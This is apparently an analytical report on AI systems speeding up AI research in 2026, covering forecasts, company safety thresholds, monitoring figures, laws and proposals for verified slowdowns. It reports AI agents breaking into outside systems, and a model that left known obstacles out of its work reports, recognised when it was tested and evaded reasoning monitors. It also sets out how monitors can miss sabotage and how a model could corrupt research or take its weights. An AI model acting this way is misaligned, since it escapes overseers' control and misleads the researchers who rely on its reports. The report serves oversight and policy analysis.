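The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI in 2027. Its authors later expected this to take longer. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

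The group changed its method in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to subtract 1 from software engineers' uplift and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If uplift were 2 and the remainder doubled every six months, uplift would be 3 after six months and 5 after a year. They extended the trend until it reached the uplift they expected from an Automated Coder. The new method made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

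Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large revision on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%.

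They base the change on METR's estimates, which imply that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase still held, the speedup from AI alone would be between 1.24 and 2.6.

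Lifland and colleagues present the revision as what follows if METR's result is right, so it does not independently confirm that result. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

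A high rate of progress also doesn't show that the rate will keep rising. The forecast depends on AI's contribution growing through 2027, but METR's study covers too short a period to show how fast that contribution is growing.

### Signs of compounding

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year, and then better agents raise this to 20. If the models gain 20 points in each of the next two years, the improvement has lasted but has not compounded. If they gain 28 and then 40, and neither staff nor compute has grown faster than before, better models are probably causing the further acceleration. METR compared one rate before October 2025 with one rate after, so its main result fits both patterns. Scores from several more generations of models could distinguish the two.

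A more direct test would measure how much each new model adds to research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that existing evaluations measure parts of the loop but not how a better model makes later research more productive. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to the rest, with the same compute for all. If the newer model scored two points higher and the teams using it got 35% more research done, the gain would be about 15% per point, the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the loop was getting stronger.

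Another sign is how much effort each successive improvement takes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches produces one large harvest, and people still have to climb for the rest. For the gains to continue, each new robot has to reach higher than the last.

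METR measured these costs in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. They made only small contributions. If each new model could start from its predecessor's best code and still find the next 1% more cheaply, AI would be improving faster than the problem was getting harder.

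A test on a small language model can't show whether large experiments will slow the loop. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI in place of the extra people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from doubling researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, millions of AI researchers would not keep progress accelerating on a fixed number of chips.

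## Thresholds and safeguards inside AI companies

AI companies first wrote most of their safety rules for a model's release, when they test the finished model and decide what customers may do with it. A model that helps to build its successor can do damage well before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents within days of each other, both involving models not available to the public, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In one of them, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board.

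Agents that do AI research also create a slower risk. A faulty model that prepares training data or grades answers can pass its faults to the next model, which then helps build the one after, whereas the harm from a faulty model that talks to customers is limited to those conversations. The subliminal learning experiment showed that a trait can pass between models through data that looks normal to people. Transformer describes a deliberate version of this risk, in which a model changes a few numbers, hides inconvenient results or steers researchers towards approaches that won't work.

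Human reviewers are supposed to catch such faults before approving the work, but they can't read most of it closely once each engineer merges many times as much code as before. Their approval is also a weak safeguard if they can't understand the change.

Faster progress also leaves less time for testing. If a safety team needs three months to test a model and the company's models gain 10 points a year, the models gain 2.5 points during the testing. At 20 points a year they gain 5, so the team's results are out of date sooner. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warns that it is also becoming harder to determine exactly how capable a model is (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Pachocki wants development to go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows.

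### Where three companies draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have capability thresholds for automated AI development. When a model reaches one, the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The table gives OpenAI's definitions from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's definition is the 2026 test in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

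| Threshold | Definition | Main evidence | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tests of debugging, kernel writing and model training | Security controls at OpenAI's "High" standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability of research agents; measured pace of progress | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
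| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Capability trends and reports from staff | An account of the risks and safeguards; pausing is largely up to Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests of research engineering | Level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting models from theft |
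| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Early-warning tests of research engineering | Level 4 of 5 on the same scale |

Google DeepMind also requires a safety case before wide internal use of a model that has crossed either threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

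OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, while Anthropic's concerns how fast the models improve. A model could cross the first long before the second, because researchers with excellent assistants may still have to wait for chips. The speed thresholds also differ widely. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which would almost meet a twofold threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical definition. It might count as "substantial" at Google DeepMind, which gives no number.

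OpenAI's survey offers a rough check on its High threshold. The median respondent in its research organisation said a team would give up 40% of its staff to keep its coding agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, the agents add two-thirds of a colleague to each person (10/6 − 1), a little less than a full assistant. But the question was hypothetical, people answered it before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and an average colleague at OpenAI may be better than a mid-career engineer.

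### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times. Under the October 2024 version, a model would cross it either by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". Effective scaling treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power, so a method that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

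Anthropic (2026) records the later changes in a public log. In March 2025 the company split the threshold into a lower one, AI R&D-4, which covered the entry-level researcher, and a higher one, AI R&D-5, which covered dramatic acceleration. A model would meet AI R&D-5 if the effective compute behind the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the test required about 35², or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

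That version had a weakness, because a company could have met it by buying a very large number of chips, without any help from AI. It was also hard to apply, since companies rarely publish the effective compute of their models.

In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic instead asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.

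Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings lead to very different results. The month before, the median respondent in a poll of its research staff had reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic would have reached the threshold on the productivity reading even if staff had overstated their gains by a factor of two, while on the capabilities reading it could still argue in August that it was just below. The test also depends on whether AI plausibly caused the change, which deals with the problem of chip purchases.

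It is sensible that an expected doubling is enough to trigger the test, because measuring one would take months of scores, and AI would be speeding up the company's work all that time. But a single cutoff works badly when the measurement is this rough. METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method alone can decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. It would be safer to apply the stricter safeguards once the plausible range includes 2, and to lift them only if better data rule out a doubling.

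On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under the older rules, if a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced Risk Reports that cover all of the company's deployed models together. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to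 have credible outsiders review them. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request such a review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy doesn't require it.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and thought the section's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. This was a serious gap, since Anthropic had admitted that its assessment relied heavily on subjective judgement.

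METR also objected that Anthropic had neglected acceleration before full automation. A company that assesses only whether AI can replace researchers will find a low risk for as long as AI can't, even if AI makes the researchers much faster. The dangers described above don't depend on replacement. If people still choose every project but the models improve twice as fast, the safety team has half as much time for each step in capability.

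This is the more important criticism, because a larger survey with better questions would not have addressed it. Anthropic partly answered it in August by saying publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2.

### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6.2 Astra

In July 2026, none of OpenAI's new models reached the High threshold for self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first model with that rating that the company released to customers. GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not reach it. A version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations followed on 23 November and also meets the High threshold, according to Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja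 ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

OpenAI used five tests, which thezvi lists in a commentary on the document:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that has to beat a reference version and give the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
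- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already-trained model on one task within a fixed budget of time and computing.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a machine learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

The largest change was in the NanoGPT test, and thezvi calls the new score a huge jump. He doesn't think the tests give a full picture on their own, but considers them good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

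Each of these tasks has a right answer or a score, which is the kind of work agents do best. None requires the model to choose a research direction, so the tests would be poor evidence for the Critical threshold, which involves a superhuman research scientist. They are a reasonable choice for the High threshold, because an engineer who assists a researcher mostly works on problems that someone else has set.

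The distinction between Astra and Sol is less convincing. Their scores on OpenAI's version of the capability index are very close, although they differ substantially on other tests. A company that applied strict safeguards to one and relaxed them for the other would be relying heavily on a few test results. But OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both.

#### The dangers OpenAI identified and its response

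OpenAI describes two main ways such a model could do harm. It could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but still weaken the safety measures of later models. The model could also use its position to obtain credentials or model weights (the parameters that training produced) and operate without permission.

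OpenAI has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightened containment during training and testing, and limited who can get less restricted access to the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the system card, explains how these measures fit together. A new model starts in a research stage, in an isolated environment without live internet access. Employees may use it for practical work only after a safety review, and customers may use it only after a second review. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about how the model behaves, and more on the model's own behaviour later.

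Isolating a model protects much better against unauthorised operation than against corrupted research. A model in a sealed environment can still write a misleading analysis, which researchers will then take out and use. To catch this, someone has to repeat the experiment or check the analysis.

#### Objections

thezvi gives OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. But he thinks the extra monitoring and testing would not be enough if it mattered most, and OpenAI's own findings give him some support. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

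The first of these matters most for AI development, because researchers depend on agents' reports to decide what to try next. An agent that skips a failed check can mislead them without planning to. The second makes all the other results harder to trust. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to attack tempting targets outside its task in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way in real work, but a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better during the test.

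The third is a problem for monitoring. However, OpenAI found that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both the model's reasoning and its actions. thezvi expects that reading the reasoning will soon help little where it is needed, and sees no plan to prevent this.

### What monitoring figures can show

Outsiders have doubted whether companies use their safeguards internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic researchers on the joint paper about an intelligence explosion, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In November, OpenAI said it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools.

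According to figures published by Anthropic, its monitoring in August 2026 covered over a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 per billion. About 50 cases a week were escalated to people. If the billion covers one month and all the escalated cases began as blocks, there were about 700 blocks a day and people saw only about 1% of them. Staff can study 50 cases a week closely, but they could hardly do that for every block.

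These figures show that a monitor exists and handles a great deal of work, but not how many harmful actions it misses. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a billion actions are harmful, and the monitor also blocks 20,000 harmless ones by mistake. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions, it blocks 20,900 in total, or one in 48,000. If it catches only 10%, it blocks 20,100, or one in 50,000. The published block rate would be almost the same in both cases, although the second monitor would miss nine times as many harmful actions.

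For the same reason, a falling block rate could mean either that agents are behaving better or that they have become harder to catch. Anthropic could find out which by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones and reporting how many the monitor stops. A monitor that judges one decision at a time would still struggle with slow sabotage, in which individually harmless steps combine to do damage.

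Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of its research computing. Companies have a lot of freedom in what they count as safety work, so they can report a higher or lower figure. For example, training a model to stay within its instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Safety's share can also fall while the amount of computing it receives rises. If research computing tripled and safety's share fell from 6% to 4%, safety teams would have twice as much computing. They might still fall behind, because they would have about three times as much other research to keep up with.

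Safety research does not always need much computing power. For example, the training runs in the experiment by Chen and colleagues took half an hour. Some teams may be short of people with good judgement, or of time with a new model before its release, and a larger share of the chips would not fix either shortage.

### OpenAI's summer restrictions

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

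The restrictions cut OpenAI's computing for Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that decline. For every 100 units of computing that Astra-class models had used, their use fell by about 59 units and other models' use rose by about 50, so the total fell by only about 9. If Astra-class models had accounted for half of all this computing, the total would have dropped by less than 5%.

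A company can therefore restrict its most capable model without stopping work, which weakens the argument that such limits are too disruptive. But these figures measure only how much computing was used. An older model might get less done with the same computing, in which case research slowed by more than 9%. Data from that week isn't enough to tell, because OpenAI was also changing its training and security rules that summer.

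The safety benefit is also uncertain. Moving work to a weaker model reduces the damage a misbehaving agent could do. But OpenAI found that Astra was much more likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its assigned task, so violations could have become more frequent if much of the work moved to Sol.

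## Laws, disclosure and outside verification

OpenAI imposed its summer restrictions on itself, so it could lift them. A law would take away that choice, but most AI laws apply when a company releases a model. By then, the model may already have helped build its successor.

### Legal duties before release

The European Union's AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market but exempts research and development before that point. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (by default, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations) have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, the possible causes of a loss of human control include models that create or improve other models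 on their own. A company that follows the code must therefore consider automated research as a risk of a model it sells. It is much less clear that the Act covers a model kept for internal research.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers AI companies' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company must review its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also manage the risks of internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable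 schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

The public can't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests. A company must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. So a company could use a model to write code and run experiments for six months without publishing anything about that model.

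SB 53 also has no clause on automated research itself. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Faster development doesn't meet that definition, and a fault that passes unnoticed from one model to the next meets it only if the company can foresee that the fault will contribute to such an incident.

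Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the bar as high, with only deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe counting. The law also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test meant to provoke it. An agent that sabotaged research might qualify, but the incident would be reported only if someone noticed it.

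California's fine is $1 million per violation, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

CalMatters describes the laws in Illinois (SB 315) and New York as similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

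### California's November proposals

In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules and speed up two new laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

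The agencies' report came out on 16 November. The table compares SB 53 with the report's main recommendations, as described by Random Lengths News, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| Subject | SB 53 | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Company describes how it uses third parties | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and use |
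| What the state sees | Company's summaries of internal risks | Verifiers' findings without redactions |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours |
| Computing used to automate AI development | No duty to disclose | Companies must disclose it |
| AI that builds AI | No limit | State may cap it |
| Emergencies | No power to stop a model | State may order an immediate shutdown |

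The cap's effect would depend heavily on how it is defined. Random Lengths News describes it as a limit on recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. No company is known to have achieved this, so such a cap would change nothing today. CalMatters describes limits on "the use of AI to design AI", which could cover most of the engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The disclosure rule also needs a definition of automated development. If an agent uses 100 GPU-hours to plan and code a set of experiments that then take 10,000 GPU-hours to run, a company could report either 100 or 10,100 GPU-hours of automated development.

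None of these proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. The week of Newsom's announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), he says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but reported only 27 cases publicly.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

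At the federal level, companies have only made promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

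Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. By mid-October six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity group SecureBio study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is at the highest level. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may publicly object to a removal.

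OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but does not seem to have announced an embedded team by early December. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." METR's Rif Saurous told California's senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues.

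METR did contradict Anthropic in November, when it found that the company's public report understated the acceleration. But although Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its inspectors. California's panel suggests that officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own, which would remove much of the pressure on auditors.

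### What an evaluator would need to see

OpenAI believes AI companies "should be required to track and publicly report" indicators of recursive self-improvement. Compulsory reports would stop companies from publishing only when the figures are favorable. Someone would still have to check the figures, and each kind of figure needs different evidence.

An evaluator needs a company's merged code and the logs of its agents' sessions to check what share of the code AI wrote. Checking Anthropic's automation index requires access to all recorded work, so that the evaluator can draw a random sample without the company's help and rate the sampled work again. If 26% of 400 sampled pieces of work were at level 4, chance could shift the result by about four percentage points either way.

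A company's computing records show how much computing went to training, experiments, safety work and customers. Without these records, outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim that safety gets 6% of research computing, or rule out extra chips as the cause of faster progress. Evaluators also need to run unreleased models on their own private tests, because a company may have tuned its models to the public tests.

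Records rarely show who had an idea, so evaluators have to ask staff. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with employees, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access. The interviews should be private because an employee may not want to tell a manager whether a celebrated result came mostly from an agent.

Anthropic's terms don't let even METR see model architecture. This protects valuable secrets, but changing the architecture is one of the main ways to improve a model. An evaluator who can't see those changes will struggle to judge how much of a model's improvement came from AI.

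### A slowdown that companies could verify

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Anthropic wrote that an agreement to slow or pause must specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it didn't propose answers.

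In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks their letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. Published evidence gives the first claim only limited support, since Anthropic rated none of its work at the highest automation level in August. But building that capacity could take years, so there is a case for starting before full automation is close.

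The November proposals give partial answers to Anthropic's questions.

| Proposal | What triggers a limit | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model is about to pass an agreed level of capability | Proof that developers can monitor it reliably | Left open |
| Amodei | Capabilities pass set limits without matching gains in safety | Safety measures catch up | Government, using official or licensed testers |
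| California's shutdown power | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | The immediate danger passes | State officials, with review by a court |

#### Choosing a measure

OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss. If L is the average loss per token, then

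perplexity = e^L

Lower perplexity is better. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the idea, accepts that companies' figures are hard to compare. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 3,000 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 1,200, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2, although the models predict the passage equally well. Measuring the loss per character would fix this but wouldn't address Pachocki's other concern, that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its perplexity figures,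 but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

#### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help improve later ones. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod" in a reactor.

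Suppose a company builds each model in 90 days, always with help from the previous one. Four models a year can then build on one another. If researchers had to wait 90 days before using each new model, the cycle would double to 180 days and the number would fall to two. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would still allow about three and a half. Researchers could keep using the older model during the wait, so work would slow rather than stop.

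A company could evade the rule by delaying the date it declares a model finished while its staff use near-final versions. Evaluators would need records of which models the staff used each day.

#### Detecting hidden training

Anthropic (2026) points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that the inputs to a training run have many other uses. Inspectors could find large data centres from their power supply and chip purchases, but it is harder to find out what the chips are being used for.

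Inspectors can compare the computing a company declares with what its chips could have done. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its declared work and idle time add up to 2.2 million, the missing 200,000 would be enough to run about 8,300 chips all day, slightly more than Microsoft used to pre-train its model. An error of 8% in the accounts could therefore hide a large training run. The check also fails if the company has chips that the inspectors don't know about.

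Even perfect accounts of large runs would miss some research, such as the agents' search for training methods described earlier, which took only about 75 GPU-hours per fault. Reinforcement learning is also hard to tell apart from serving customers, because in both cases the chips spend much of their time running a model.

### Objections and replies

The main objection to a slowdown is that it would let China catch up. InfoCom reports that President Donald Trump has used this argument to call for lighter rules and warned that strict ones could slow American progress. He has called talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

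OpenAI replies that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground, and cites what it lost through its own pause in September. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies can go more slowly without falling behind. Neither reply removes the problem entirely, because an American standard doesn't bind Chinese developers, and export controls allow a slowdown only for as long as the American lead lasts. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification methods.

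Secrecy is a practical obstacle to verification, because records that prove compliance can also reveal how to build a better model. Verifiers who report in confidence to a government, as California proposes, would solve much of this problem within one country. Companies would be far less willing to open the same records to inspectors from a rival state, so an international agreement would probably have to rely on cruder evidence, such as the total amount of computing.

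*Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But it warns that rules on self-improvement could treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, holding back research that benefits medicine, economic growth and national security. This is a good argument against a broad cap like the one CalMatters describes. It is weaker against a waiting period, which would still let researchers use every model but the newest.

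Others distrust Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the June essay appeared a week after the company filed for its share offering and months after it dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. Trump's adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, which the company denies. These suspicions are a reason to let outsiders write and enforce the rules, but they don't show that the rules would be bad.

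Some politicians think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next major model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it shows no clear sign that investors objected to the delay.

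Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which could bring new federal rules closer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Trump still opposes broad restrictions, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.
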